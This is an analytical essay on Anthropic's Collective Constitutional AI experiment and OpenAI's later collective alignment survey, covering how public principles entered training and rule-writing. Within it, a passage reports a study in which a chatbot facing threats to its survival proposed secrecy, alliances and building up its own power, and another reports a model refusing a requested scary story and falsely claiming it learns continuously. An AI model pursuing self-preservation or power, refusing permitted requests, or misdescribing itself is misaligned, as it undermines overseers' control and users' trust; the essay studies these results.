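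Short tags can make principles look more alike than they are. For example, Huang and colleagues list privacy as a similarity. The public's version favours the response that "least invades privacy", while Anthropic's favours the one with the least private information "belonging to others". A chatbot that keeps asking a user about her divorce may break the first rule without breaking the second. Huang and colleagues also match the public's principle on contributing to "the good of humans" with one that favours responses implying that the AI "only has desires for the good of humanity", but a response can contribute to people's good without implying anything about the AI's desires.

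Some of the overlap also comes from the seed statements based on Anthropic's list, so the 50% is best treated as a rough description of the subjects covered.

The differences are clearer. These counts are approximate, because some principles cover several subjects:

| Subject | Public's list (75) | Anthropic's list (58) |
|---|---|---|
| Being impartial, objective or balanced | 4 | 0 |
| Access for people with disabilities | 1 | 0 |
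| Non-Western or less wealthy cultures | 0 | 4 |
| Medical, legal or financial advice | 0 | 3 |
| Suitability for children | 0 | 1 |
| The AI's own desires, feelings or interests | 1 | 12 |

The public's constitution doesn't mention non-Western cultures, probably because everyone who voted lived in the United States. A seed statement on respecting non-Western perspectives missed the cut-off, although a majority of participants may have agreed with it.

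The public may have wanted something different from what Anthropic wanted on professional advice. The statement "AI should not give advice" failed because few people agreed with it. Anthropic's three principles discourage the chatbot from giving medical, legal or financial advice but allow general questions on those subjects. A company has some reasons for caution that its users lack, such as the risk of a lawsuit. Someone who can't afford a lawyer may well prefer a chatbot that gives legal advice anyway.

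The two constitutions differ most on the AI's own desires. Anthropic's list has principles against an AI wanting power, caring about its own survival or insisting on its own identity. The public's only principle of this kind favours the response with "the least jealousy towards humans". Merging accounts for only two statements of the gap. Most participants were probably thinking of the chatbots they knew. The instructions asked about rules for a chatbot, and one of the public's principles describes AI as "a tool". People who work at an AI company are much more likely to worry about a future system that seeks power.

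The public's list is also more positive in tone. By a rough count, 28 of its 75 principles (37%) are about having less of something bad, compared with just over half of Anthropic's. The difference seems real, although the researchers added to it a little when they reworded the public's statements as principles. For example, they turned "Ai should not lie" into a principle about being truthful.

It is unclear whether positive or negative principles are better for training. Kyrychenko and colleagues had a language model choose between responses according to one principle at a time. Its choices matched people's preferences more closely when the principle was positive ("most reliable") than when it was negative ("least unreliable"). But when they trained models on a constitution, the models followed the negative principles well and struggled with the positive ones. The public's positive wording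 may therefore describe people's preferences more accurately but be harder to teach to a model.

### Principles that leave the decision to the model

Some of the public's principles use phrases as vague as "most acceptable", "more convenient" or "as smart as possible", so their meaning depends mostly on how the grader model interprets them. To choose the most acceptable response, for example, the grader has to rely on the idea of acceptability it learned from its training data and from Anthropic.

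Anthropic's list has vague principles too, including one on "more acceptable behavior". According to Kyrychenko and colleagues, earlier research found that a few general principles about the good of humanity were enough to make an assistant relatively harmless, while specific principles were more useful for steering details. But Anthropic's most successful broad principle also gives the grader specific things to avoid, such as toxic, racist or sexist responses, which "most acceptable" does not.

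*Beyond Preferences* makes coherence one of its criteria for judging a constitution, meaning that the principles don't contradict each other. The public's list doesn't fully meet this standard. Suppose a user has just learned that he has pancreatic cancer and asks about his chances of survival. One principle favours the response most likely to answer openly and "without filter", which suggests giving him the figures, while another favours the "least scary" response, which suggests withholding them.

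CCAI left conflicts between principles, such as those favouring frankness and those favouring reassurance, to the model. The model draws one principle for each comparison, so it may never have to weigh frankness against reassurance. It will favour whichever one the drawn principle supports. Over many comparisons, the balance depends partly on how many principles support each. The three people who merged the statements therefore also influenced trade-offs that nobody had voted on.

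Anthropic's 2023 list had no order of priority either. But Anthropic had chosen which principles to repeat and could see how a model behaved, so it had some control over the balance between them. Huang and colleagues wrote that choosing between conflicting principles would need much more human input and care. One way to get that input would be to show participants the man's question with a frank answer and a gentle one, and ask which they prefer.

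### Did participants really agree?

The low polarisation index (PI = 1 − |share agreeing − share disagreeing|) is part of the evidence that participants agreed with each other. It is the same whichever side is larger, so a statement that nearly everyone rejects, such as one that AI should be an ordained minister, also reasonably counts as evidence of agreement.

Passes are more of a problem, because a statement that everyone passed on would have an index of 1, the same as one that split the public in half. The researchers therefore also calculated an adjusted index, which multiplies the first by the share of votes that weren't passes and would be 0 for a statement everyone passed on. The median adjusted index was 0.23, compared with 0.25 before the adjustment, so passes made little difference to the overall result.

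The index can also hide a united minority. Suppose 90% of participants agree with a statement, and the 10% who disagree all belong to one religious group. The index is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, which is better than the median, even though the statement completely divides that group from everyone else.

A low index is evidence that people agreed with the sentences they read, but much weaker evidence that they agreed on how a chatbot should behave. For example, one principle favours the response that "least promotes extreme beliefs". A participant who thinks banning all abortions is extreme and one who thinks allowing them late in pregnancy is extreme could both vote for this principle, then disagree about almost every answer a chatbot gives on abortion. Huang and colleagues accept that people may agree on a principle but not on how to apply it.

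The researchers left out demographic comparisons to protect participants' privacy and to avoid claiming that a few people spoke for a whole group. These are good reasons for caution, but comparing broad age groups would have carried little risk with about 1,000 participants. Huang and colleagues published anonymised demographics, so if other researchers can link them to the votes, they could still check whether any large group rejected a principle that the constitution attributes to the public.

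## What did training on the public's constitution change in the model?

Compared with training on Anthropic's own constitution, training on the public's made the model slightly less biased on one test and apparently more willing to give direct answers about facts. The two models did about equally well on most other tests. But the researchers trained only one final model on each constitution and had no measure of how closely either model followed its principles.

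### How a principle enters training

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes a method with two stages. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful response, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. It criticises and rewrites this answer four times, each time in light of a randomly drawn principle. The developers then train another model to imitate the rewritten answers.

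In the second stage, the grader model compares pairs of that model's responses and estimates the probability that each is better under the principle drawn for that comparison. If the grader gives one response a 90% probability, the preference model learns to score it well above the other, but it learns almost nothing from a comparison where the probabilities are close to even.

Bai and colleagues used 182,831 of these comparisons. If CCAI used a similar number, each of the public's 75 principles was used in about 2,400, and each of Anthropic's 58 in about 3,150. But the prompts were attempts to provoke harmful replies. A grader comparing two replies about wifi hacking has little basis for deciding which is more accessible to people with disabilities, so most of the comparisons on that principle may have had no effect.

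Both CCAI models used the same set of prompts. In their announcement, Huang and colleagues called this "likely a mistake" because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to the prompts. They noticed the problem too late to fix it. They could have added prompts for each principle, such as a blind user asking for directions through a railway station for the principle on disability access.

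The public's principles also didn't affect the human ratings of helpfulness, which were the same for both models. Bai and colleagues had used 135,296 such ratings, so a large part of what the preference model learned didn't depend on the constitution.

It is less clear how Huang and colleagues used the public's principles in the first stage. They list the principles only as instructions for a grader choosing between two responses, and don't explain how they adapted these for criticising and rewriting a single response. If both models used the same instructions in that stage, the public influenced only the second stage.

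### Keeping everything else the same

Huang and colleagues wanted any difference between the Public and Standard models to come from the constitutions, so they used the same pre-training data, settings, number of training steps and random seed for both. The seed is the number that fixes the sequence of random choices during training.

The two models were the size of Claude Instant, a small commercial model Anthropic offered at the time, and their small size kept down the time and cost of training. The researchers also tested Claude Instant 1.2, but only to check that their training had worked. It has product features that the other two lack, so a comparison with it can't isolate the effect of a constitution.

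The first versions of both models were annoying. One responded to "hey" by apologising for its previous "inappropriate and harmful" responses, although it hadn't given any. The preference model had been trained on so much harmlessness data that it rewarded harmless responses far more than helpful ones. Huang and colleagues reduced the weight of that data until human evaluations showed a better balance between helpfulness and harmlessness.

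Neither constitution specified this weight, but it may well have changed the models more than the choice of constitution did. Someone who voted for "AI should be respectful" had no say in how much respect should count against usefulness. The researchers also doubted that they could have trained the models without help from the method's original developers, so an outside group would probably struggle to repeat the experiment.

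### The scores

Huang and colleagues report these results:

| Test | Public model | Standard model | Claude Instant 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge and language) | 72.3% | 72.4% | 73.2% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 85.6% | 85.2% | 86.4% |
| Helpfulness, Elo points | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 | 0 |
| Harmlessness, Elo points | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 | 0 |

MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects, and GSM8K consists of maths word problems. The researchers included these benchmarks, which are unrelated to the public's principles, to check that training on different values hadn't damaged the model's knowledge or reasoning, and it evidently hadn't.

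The other two scores come from people. Paid American raters chatted with two models at once and chose the response they preferred at each turn, with 500 comparisons for each pair of models. Elo, a rating system best known from chess, converts the share of wins into points, and Claude Instant has a score of 0 by definition. For a gap of *D* points, the expected share of wins for the higher-rated model is:

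share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

Raters would choose the Standard model's response 50.3% of the time for helpfulness, where it leads by 2 points, and about 53% of the time for harmlessness, where it leads by 22.

The paper describes the harmlessness result inconsistently. Its main text calls the gap between the two models "only just statistically significant", while its abstract says they performed equivalently. Its table labels the row "harmfulness", which would make the Standard model the more harmful one, but this is probably a slip because the text discusses harmlessness throughout.

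In the announcement eight months earlier, Huang and colleagues had reported no significant differences in helpfulness or harmlessness, which seems the safer description. If two models were equally harmless, about one in six sets of 500 comparisons would still split at least as unevenly as 53 to 47. The published scores also use each model's results against Claude Instant, which strengthens the evidence a little. A small harmlessness advantage for the Standard model would make sense, since about a third of Anthropic's principles mention harm.

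### Lower bias, but why?

The clearest difference was on the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), which asks questions that the given information can't answer. A question might describe a 25-year-old and a 70-year-old applying for the same job, then ask which is bad with computers. The right response is that there's no way to know. A model that names the older applicant is relying on a stereotype, and doing so repeatedly raises its bias score.

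The Public model had a lower bias score than the Standard model on all nine subjects: age, disability, gender identity, nationality, physical appearance, race or ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation, and socioeconomic status. It also scored lower than Claude Instant on six of them. Huang and colleagues call the difference between the Public and Standard models "clear but small".

The biggest reductions were for disability and physical appearance. Huang and colleagues suggest that the public's emphasis on accessibility may explain the reduction for disability. This is possible, but the public's list doesn't mention physical appearance, so something else must explain that reduction.

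One possible explanation for the lower bias scores is that the model became more cautious. The public's list favours responses that are least likely to give information without high confidence and that best represent the AI as not having definite answers. A model that learned to admit uncertainty would do better on BBQ whichever group a question was about, so its bias score could fall on all nine subjects at once. Researchers could check this by adding the missing information to each question, for instance that the younger applicant couldn't open a spreadsheet. A model that had only become more cautious would then answer too often that there was no way to know.

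The nine results are also weaker evidence than nine independent tests would be, because they all come from the same two models, and a single accident of training could have affected all of them. The paper nevertheless concludes that the result "validates" the ability of public participation to reduce bias, which is a strong conclusion to draw from one pair of models.

### The public's model was less like the public

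OpinionQA measures how closely a model's answers to opinion polls resemble those of Americans. It takes questions from Pew Research Center surveys and compares the model's answers with those of political groups from very conservative to very liberal. Scores range from 0 to 1, and a higher score means a closer match.

The opinions of both the Public and Standard models were slightly closer to those of liberals than to those of conservatives. The difference was statistically significant, and the choice of constitution didn't measurably change it. But the Public model, which was trained on principles from a sample of Americans, matched the opinions of every political group less closely than the Standard model did, by 2 to 3 percentage points.

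Huang and colleagues believe this happened because the Public model declined to give an opinion more often, probably due to the principles on impartiality. Declining makes a model look less like people who answer a survey, whatever their politics. The researchers could test this by rescoring only the questions both models answered. If the gap disappeared, refusals would be the likely cause.

If this explanation is right, the lower score isn't a failure, because participants asked for an AI that is "as unbiased and objective as possible", not one that shares their views on gun control. A high score on OpinionQA would arguably have been worse, since the model would have had to express some group's opinions to get it.

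### How the models answered the same prompts

To find differences that the standard tests might miss, two of the researchers read both constitutions and wrote prompts that they hoped would produce different responses. Some of the results:

| Prompt | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the moon landing was faked | No; explains that the evidence is overwhelming | Has no view on controversial claims |
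| Whether climate change is real | Makes no judgement, but reports the scientific consensus that it is | Makes no judgement |
| Whether to legalise murder | Can't recommend it, because human life is valuable | Won't give suggestions about legalising harmful acts |
| Whether to ban dogfights to the death | Yes, because they are cruel | Isn't comfortable giving advice on the subject |
| A request for a very scary story about death | Declines | Writes one |
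| Whether it can learn new things | Claims to learn continuously | Explains that it can't |

The Public model gives the better answer on the moon landing. It tells a user who has just watched a conspiracy video the truth, while the other model gives a noncommittal answer. The difference is smaller in the murder example, where neither model supports legalisation but only the Public model gives a reason.

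Huang and colleagues attribute the Public model's direct answers on science to the public's emphasis on objectivity. An equally good explanation is that the public's list lacks some of Anthropic's principles, such as the one favouring the response least likely to imply that the AI has "preferences, feelings, opinions, or religious beliefs". A grader applying that principle could easily prefer a response that claims to have no view on the moon landing. The Public model may have given a better answer because it wasn't trained to avoid having opinions. To test this, researchers could train a third model on Anthropic's list without that principle and ask it about the moon landing.

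The Public model was more forthcoming here but refused more often on OpinionQA. The researchers attribute this to objectivity, which they argue favours answering factual questions and staying out of political ones. This explanation fits the answer about the moon landing but not the one about dogfights, where the model gave a clear opinion on what the law should be. Perhaps the model had learned to avoid giving opinions only on issues where many people disagree.

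The model's refusal to tell a scary story shows how a principle can backfire. The public's list favours the "least scary" response, but few participants probably meant to ban ghost stories. The user had asked to be scared, so refusing was neither helpful nor creative, and both qualities are also on the list. The paper links the refusal to the "least scary" principle, but the model's explanation was about "graphic depictions of death or violence", so the principles on violence may have contributed too.

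The answer about learning is worse because it's false. The Public model claimed that its creators were "constantly training" it and that more data made it smarter. A trained model doesn't learn from new data unless its developer trains it again. The claim echoes the public's principle favouring the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement", which rewards a response for *sounding* as if the model learns. The public's several principles on truthfulness evidently didn't prevent the false claim. Huang and colleagues note that the answer agrees with the principle on learning, but don't mention that it's false.

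The researchers also asked the models whether they agreed with a principle from the public's list that opposes giving information without high confidence. The paper's main text quotes the Public model as agreeing that accuracy "should be a high priority". In the appendix, the full answer adds that holding back or qualifying information because of low confidence "could limit transparency and meaningful exchange", which is close to disagreeing with the principle. Even full agreement would not show that the model follows the principle.

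These examples illustrate what the constitutions may have changed, but they can't show how often the models differed. The researchers chose prompts to bring out differences and printed one response from each model, although a model's responses to the same prompt can vary. They describe the Public model as giving substantive answers "more frequently" but report no counts. In ordinary use, the difference may be hard to notice. According to the announcement, the raters followed the procedure from the original Constitutional AI paper, in which Bai and colleagues told raters to prefer a response that explained its objections to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. That instruction should have favoured the Public model if it was less evasive, yet its harmlessness score was no higher.

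### One run for each constitution

Giving both models the same random seed doesn't remove the effect of chance. The seed controls things like the order of the training examples, but the models diverge as soon as their constitutions lead to different choices, and small chance differences can then grow over thousands of steps. The Public model's lower bias might reverse with another seed, and a single pair of models isn't enough to tell. Training five models on each constitution with different seeds would show whether models trained on different constitutions differed more than models trained on the same one.

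Even if the two models reliably differed, it would be unclear which feature of their constitutions caused the difference. The public's constitution covers different subjects, but it is also longer, less repetitive and more positive in tone. A third model, trained on a version that repeated the public's most popular ideas, would have helped separate the effect of the public's values from that of the researchers' editing.

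The most important gap is that Huang and colleagues did not test whether a model followed its constitution, which they leave to future work. Without that test, it's impossible to know whether participants who asked for an AI that admits its flaws, or that respects personal boundaries, got a model that does so more often. The paper gives a test result or example for only a few of the 75 principles.

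### Other experiments with different constitutions

In the month it announced CCAI, Anthropic also published stronger evidence that changing a constitution changes what a model learns. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) compared two sets of principles on the same questions and pairs of responses. One set targeted five traits, including stated desires for power and for self-preservation. The other contained only different wordings of the question of which response was best for humanity.

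Researchers trained a preference model on the choices made under each set of principles, one targeted at particular traits and one general, then tested whether it preferred harmless answers to risky ones. The targeted principles worked slightly better on the traits they addressed. The general principles did nearly as well on some traits but poorly on an AI's insistence on its own identity, where the preference model chose the harmless answer only about 60% of the time. The general principles did better on a separate test of more conventional harmful content.

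Kundu and colleagues also trained chatbots and asked them what they would do if others might take away something essential to their survival. In a typical answer, a chatbot with a standard constitution suggested secrecy, alliances and "building up my own power". One with a constitution based on the good of humanity typically answered that it wouldn't deceive or harm anyone just to survive. The constitutions may not explain the whole difference, because the two chatbots' preference models were also trained on different prompts.

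This matters for CCAI because the Public and Standard constitutions differ most on the AI's own desires, and several of the good-for-humanity principles appear almost word for word in Anthropic's list. If the constitutions had a large effect anywhere, it was probably on these desires, but Huang and colleagues report no results on a model's stated desire for power or survival. Kundu and colleagues had used ready-made tests for both, so running them on the two CCAI models would have been an obvious next step.

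In their results, the good-for-humanity principles also seemed to work only in a preference model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts during training), not in one with 52 billion. CCAI's choice of a smaller model to save time and money may therefore have weakened the effect of the public's vaguer principles. Drawing on the same study, *Alignment as Jurisprudence* adds that a model left to interpret a vague principle may favour the perspectives most common in its training data.

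### Whether the grader follows the principle

A constitution can influence training only if it changes the grader's choices. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) provides evidence that it can. The researchers derived separate constitutions from the preferences of two groups of people and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, use each one to judge responses. They measured how often its choices matched the people's.

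| Constitution given to GPT-4o | Match with group A's choices | Match with group B's choices |
|---|---|---|
| From group A | 77% | 38% |
| From group B | 50% | 61% |

Each constitution worked much better for the group it came from. Group A's constitution predicted group B's choices less than 50% of the time, which is worse than chance. So principles from different publics can lead a grader to different decisions, at least when the publics disagree. CCAI selected principles that both opinion groups supported, and about half of the ideas in its constitution overlapped with Anthropic's, so its constitution probably changed the grader's decisions less.

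The grader's choices don't guarantee that the trained model will follow the principle. Kyrychenko and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet investigated how well a Constitutional AI model follows each principle it was trained on. They compared a trained model's responses with those of a baseline model, one principle at a time, and found that trained models follow negative principles better than positive ones.

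*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for such a pattern. It argues that a model can check a prohibition with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a response contains instructions for making weapons, while a positive preference has no clear end point. This may be true of prohibitions, but most of the negative principles in CCAI aren't prohibitions. "Choose the response that is least scary" requires a comparison, just as "most friendly" does, and has no clear end point either.

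### Which principles have room to make a difference

A principle can't change a model's answers much if the model already follows it. *MedConstBench* (2026) tested ten language models on medical ethics under four constitutions. The models already scored highly on beneficence, or acting for the patient's good, and no constitution changed that score much. Their scores on respecting patients' autonomy and on justice started lower and changed the most.

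Something similar may have happened in CCAI. Most of the public's principles are about being polite, helpful or honest, and both models had already learned a good deal about this from the human ratings of helpfulness. The public's more unusual requests, such as asking for clarification or pointing users to other sources, could have changed the model's answers more. For example, when Huang and colleagues asked both models whether the weather was "really squirbly", only the Public model asked the user to rephrase the question. Counting how often each model did this over a few hundred unclear prompts would have taken little work and been more informative than another maths test.

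The training method can matter more than the wording of the principles. *Reflect* (2026) used one set of 12 principles to generate training data, then trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, in two ways. Before this training, the model's responses got an average rating of 1.68 for following the principles. A copy trained on pairs of better and worse responses got only 1.70, while a copy trained to imitate good responses got 4.60. If the public's principles had little effect on the Public model, the reason may be the training method rather than what the public wrote.

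Clear principles can still conflict. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve leading models on scenarios that forced a choice between two principles, and linked differences in their behaviour to contradictions and ambiguities in the developers' written rules. The same approach would suit the Public constitution. Researchers could ask a model trained on it for a scary story in many different ways, and count how often it prioritises being helpful over being the least scary.

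All of these tests have been hard to run, partly because every new constitution needs a new round of training. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) instead trains a model to reason about principles in general, by drafting a response, checking it against each principle and revising it. A developer can then give the model a new constitution when it answers, without retraining it. The researchers tested the model on principles it hadn't seen in training. Someone could have such a model answer the same thousand prompts using the public's 275 original statements, the merged list and Anthropic's list, to see which of the editors' decisions changed the answers.

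## What carried over into the developers' own rules and released models?

Only a few of the public's answers have visibly changed the companies' own rules. Anthropic took one principle from CCAI for its Claude 3 models, and OpenAI reworded a passage on political content after a later survey. Both companies have since rewritten large parts of their rules, and neither seems to have tested whether public input made a released model behave differently.

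### One principle in Claude 3

Anthropic trained the Public model for research and doesn't appear to have offered it to customers, but it did use part of the public's constitution. In the model card for Claude 3, a family of models released in March 2024, Anthropic wrote that it had added a principle on respect for disability rights, which came from its CCAI research.

The principle on disability was easy for Anthropic to accept because its 2023 list didn't mention disability and few customers were likely to object. The list also lacked anything on being impartial or balanced, but Anthropic credited CCAI only with the principle on disability.

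Anthropic also said that the principle reduced stereotype bias. That fits the CCAI results, in which disability was one of the subjects where bias fell most. But Claude 3 differed from earlier Claude models in many ways, so comparing them can't show the effect of one principle. To measure that effect, Anthropic would have needed to train the same model with and without the principle and give both versions the same test. The CCAI comparison doesn't show it either, because the Public model was trained on all 75 principles at once.

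Participants had asked for an AI that disabled people can use easily, which isn't quite the same as a less biased one, and a test of stereotypes doesn't measure it. For example, a model could stop assuming that wheelchair users are unemployed and still give a blind user directions based on the colour of the signs.

### Anthropic's new constitution

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution is long prose rather than a list, which makes it much harder to trace a single statement from a vote into the final text. Anthropic said in its announcement that it had asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for feedback. Experts in law or philosophy may well improve a draft, but their feedback doesn't show what the public thinks of it.

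Some of the public's themes appear in the new document, which puts great weight on honesty and includes an instruction for Claude to be even-handed on political subjects. CCAI's participants had wanted political balance when Anthropic's own list had no principle on it. But Anthropic could easily have written the same passage without CCAI, because a company with customers in both parties has an obvious reason not to take sides. Anthropic did name CCAI as the source of the disability principle.

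### From pilots to a survey at OpenAI

OpenAI's public record is longer. When it announced its Collective Alignment team in January 2024, it promised pilots that would use the grant teams' prototypes to help steer its models. About 13 months later, it published a major update to its Model Spec. In the announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI said that early findings from pilot studies with about 1,000 people had directly informed some of the changes, but it didn't say which ones.

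The company described its next attempt much more fully in August of that year. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts. For every prompt, they ranked four responses and explained their choices. OpenAI generated three of the responses to reflect different realistic opinions on how to answer, and took the fourth from GPT-4o. Hitzig and colleagues later analysed the participants' answers.

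OpenAI picked prompts on which reasonable people might disagree. In one sample prompt, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Collective Alignment*, a user asks for a "steamy novella" about honeymooners in Santorini and allows explicit language. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. About a third lived in the United States, and the other 18 countries averaged about 37 participants each, too few to say much about opinion in any one of them.

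The survey differed in kind from the exercise OpenAI had promised. The account of the survey doesn't mention the grant teams' prototypes, and participants ranked responses without discussing them with each other. The design most resembles the Case Law team's plan to have the public rate possible responses to particular cases.

Showing people responses was probably more useful than asking them to comment on the Model Spec, which is long and fairly technical. But it meant participants never voted on a rule. To compare their views with the Spec, OpenAI first had to decide which response to each prompt best fit the Spec.

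### What 80% agreement means

OpenAI left that decision to a language model, which it calls the Model Spec Ranker. The ranker used the Spec to rank the same four responses. With GPT-5 Thinking as the ranker, people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

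OpenAI concluded that people largely agree with the Spec, but its average agreement figure of 80% is hard to interpret because the company doesn't explain how it calculated agreement. It may have counted the pairs of responses that a participant and the ranker put in the same order. Four responses make six pairs. If the participant and the ranker agree only on which response is worst, they will match on the three pairs that include it and, by chance, on about half of the other three. That gives 4.5 out of six, or 75%. By that measure, an average of 80% could reflect broad support for the Spec or little more than a shared dislike of one bad response.

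The choice of prompts, by contrast, probably lowered agreement. OpenAI deliberately chose subjects that divide people, so agreement would presumably have been higher on everyday requests such as fixing a spreadsheet.

A more serious problem is that the ranker had learned about human preferences before it was given the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that this training probably influenced how it applied the rules. Where a rule was vague, the ranker may have ranked responses partly by what people usually like, and people would then have agreed with it regardless of what was in the Spec. OpenAI's example is a rule that the model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, which different readers could interpret in ways that produce quite different rankings.

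Hitzig and colleagues found that participants' ratings of written criteria matched their rankings in only 61% of pairs, which is another reason for suspicion. It would be odd if a company's rulebook described people's choices much better than criteria those people had rated themselves, although the two figures may come from different calculations.

OpenAI could have had the same model rank the responses without the Spec, or with some of its rules reversed. If agreement had stayed near 80%, the Spec would have explained little of it.

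The results for individual subjects depend even more on one model, GPT-5 Thinking, because it also graded how relevant each conversation was to each section of the Spec, from 1 to 5, and OpenAI counted only those with a 5. OpenAI therefore relied on the same model to determine both which conversations tested a rule and what the rule required in them.

### How rankings became proposals

OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into changes to the Spec. In the automated one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements and suggested new wording. The team then gave the revised Spec to the ranker and kept the suggestions that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. The reasoning model produced many of the same proposals whether it was shown conversations in large batches or one at a time.

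In the other method, a researcher read the responses and suggested changes. A model then checked whether participants' written reasons supported the intent behind each change, opposed it or didn't address it. OpenAI found that the researcher could notice things the automated method missed. In one conversation, for example, the researcher inferred that participants would value attention to indirect signs of suicidal intent. But a researcher can't read every response if OpenAI surveys many more people.

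The automated method rewards wording that makes the ranker agree with participants, whether or not they would want that wording as a rule, and adding more participants wouldn't fix this. If participants happened to prefer the longer responses, a rule favouring length would raise the score, even if nobody had asked for long answers.

Checking with the participants would have caught such mistakes, but they never saw the final proposals. OpenAI's staff revised the proposals by hand during internal review, and the company acknowledges that its interpretation may not match what people meant. CCAI also skipped this check, although Konya and colleagues had shown in 2023 that a final vote on each clause was affordable. OpenAI could also reach some of its participants again, since Hitzig and colleagues included returning participants in their follow-up. Showing a few hundred of them the old and new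 wording side by side would have been a small addition.

### What OpenAI adopted

OpenAI sorted the proposals into clarifications and changes of principle. A clarification changed ambiguous wording where participants wanted something the Spec's principles already supported. A change of principle was a proposal for something the Spec ruled out.

The table compares three proposals with the version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) from two months later. Two summaries of OpenAI's August announcement describe its decisions on the proposals: *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) by OwnYourAI, a company that sells AI services, and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025).

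| Proposal | OpenAI's decision | October 2025 Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Make it clearer that the model may write political content for a broad audience | Adopted | Includes the new wording |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted, because of the risk of large-scale political targeting | Still bars it |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred, because safeguards need more research and product work | Still bars it by default |

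The adopted change was modest. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content" as long as it didn't exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new text allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience" on the same condition, and adds that this applies whatever the topic, politician, party or campaign. Both versions allow a user to get a speech in favour of a candidate. The new sentence could still matter if models had been refusing such requests whenever they named a real politician.

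OwnYourAI calls this "one of the adopted changes", so there may have been others. A likely candidate is an example in the October Spec in which a user asks for a paragraph arguing that conversion therapy is outdated and harmful. The model should write it, and OpenAI notes that pseudo-scientific practices can be critiqued. The example matches one of the gaps in the survey, but the Spec doesn't give its origin.

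### Why OpenAI turned down the rest

OpenAI had a fairly good reason for rejecting tailored political content. Participants compared four responses to a single request, and a letter written to persuade one neighbour looks harmless. OpenAI recognised that its survey hadn't prompted them to consider wider effects, such as a campaign sending a different letter to each of ten million voters. It also recognised that more consequential changes would first require more deliberation and expert input.

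That is also an argument for consulting the public again. OpenAI was responding to the danger of mass targeting, which participants had never heard about. It could have explained the danger to the same participants and asked them to rank the responses again. If most had changed their minds, OpenAI would have had public support for its rule. Otherwise, it would at least have known that it was overruling a considered opinion.

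One of the Spec's examples shows how hard the rule is to apply. A 41-year-old father of two daughters, who is interested in AI policy, is thinking of voting for Candidate X and asks the assistant to change his mind. The assistant should decline to tailor its arguments to him, because otherwise anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate. It may offer general arguments for the other candidate and information relevant to his interests. But the approved response also suggests what he might consider about AI and what might concern him as a parent of young daughters, which many readers would call tailoring.

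OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions*, which are separate from the Model Spec, also bar users from creating individualised or segmented campaign messages for distribution, even if a human reviews each one before sending it. The adopted wording therefore allows a persuasive speech about a candidate, but a campaign still may not use ChatGPT to produce targeted emails.

OpenAI disagreed less with participants about erotica. A large share of them wanted the model to be able to write it for consenting adults, and the company said this matched what it already intended. But it pointed out that participants had compared the responses without considering children's safety or the risk that users would become emotionally reliant on a chatbot.

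Seven weeks after OpenAI published the survey, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Says ChatGPT Will Permit Adult Erotica After Age Checks* (2025). The announcement drew criticism, which Altman rejected in a post on X, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (2025).

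The survey probably wasn't the cause of OpenAI's move towards a "grown-up mode". In the October Spec, OpenAI traces its interest in the idea to users and developers who supported it after the first Model Spec came out in May 2024, more than a year before the survey results. The survey may have reassured OpenAI that the idea was popular outside its own customer base. The October Spec also kept the default ban, almost two weeks after Altman's announcement, and said only that the company was exploring how to lift it.

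### Easier to change at the bottom

The chance that OpenAI would accept a proposal also depended on where the rule stood in the Model Spec's order of authority. There are five levels:

1. Root rules, which nobody can override in a conversation
2. System rules, which only OpenAI can change
3. Developer instructions, from companies that build products on OpenAI's models
4. User instructions, including defaults that a user can explicitly override
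5. Guidelines, which the model can set aside if the context suggests that the user wants something else

OpenAI wrote that the higher a rule was in this order, the less likely it was to adopt a change to it. In the October 2025 Spec, the rules on political manipulation and hateful content are at root level, and the rule on erotica is at system level. The conversion therapy example falls under the rule on hateful content. The three subjects on which participants disagreed most with the Spec therefore all fall under rules at the top two levels, where OpenAI was least likely to make changes.

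This order makes sense because many of the highest rules protect people outside the conversation, such as the victim of a bomb or a voter whom someone wants to manipulate, and a survey of 1,000 people seems a weak basis for relaxing them. But it gives the public the most influence over behaviour that users can already change themselves. Users can get around a guideline against swearing by asking the model to talk like a pirate, for example, but if they think the rule on political content is too strict, they can only try to persuade OpenAI to change it.

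Public input on the lower levels is still worth having, because many people never change the defaults. A user who doesn't know she can ask for a blunter answer will get whatever OpenAI has chosen.

### The Model Spec in 2026

OpenAI still counts collective alignment among its ways of gathering public feedback. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says the company has made many changes in response to feedback forms, public critiques and "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs", but doesn't say how many came from each. The source matters because people choose to fill in feedback forms, often because something annoyed them, while a survey can include people who would never have written to OpenAI.

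OpenAI still makes the final decisions. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the text. The public has no vote at that stage, and OpenAI hasn't committed to accepting proposals that reach a certain level of support. Public input is therefore still advisory, as the Collective Intelligence Project admitted most alignment assemblies were in 2023.

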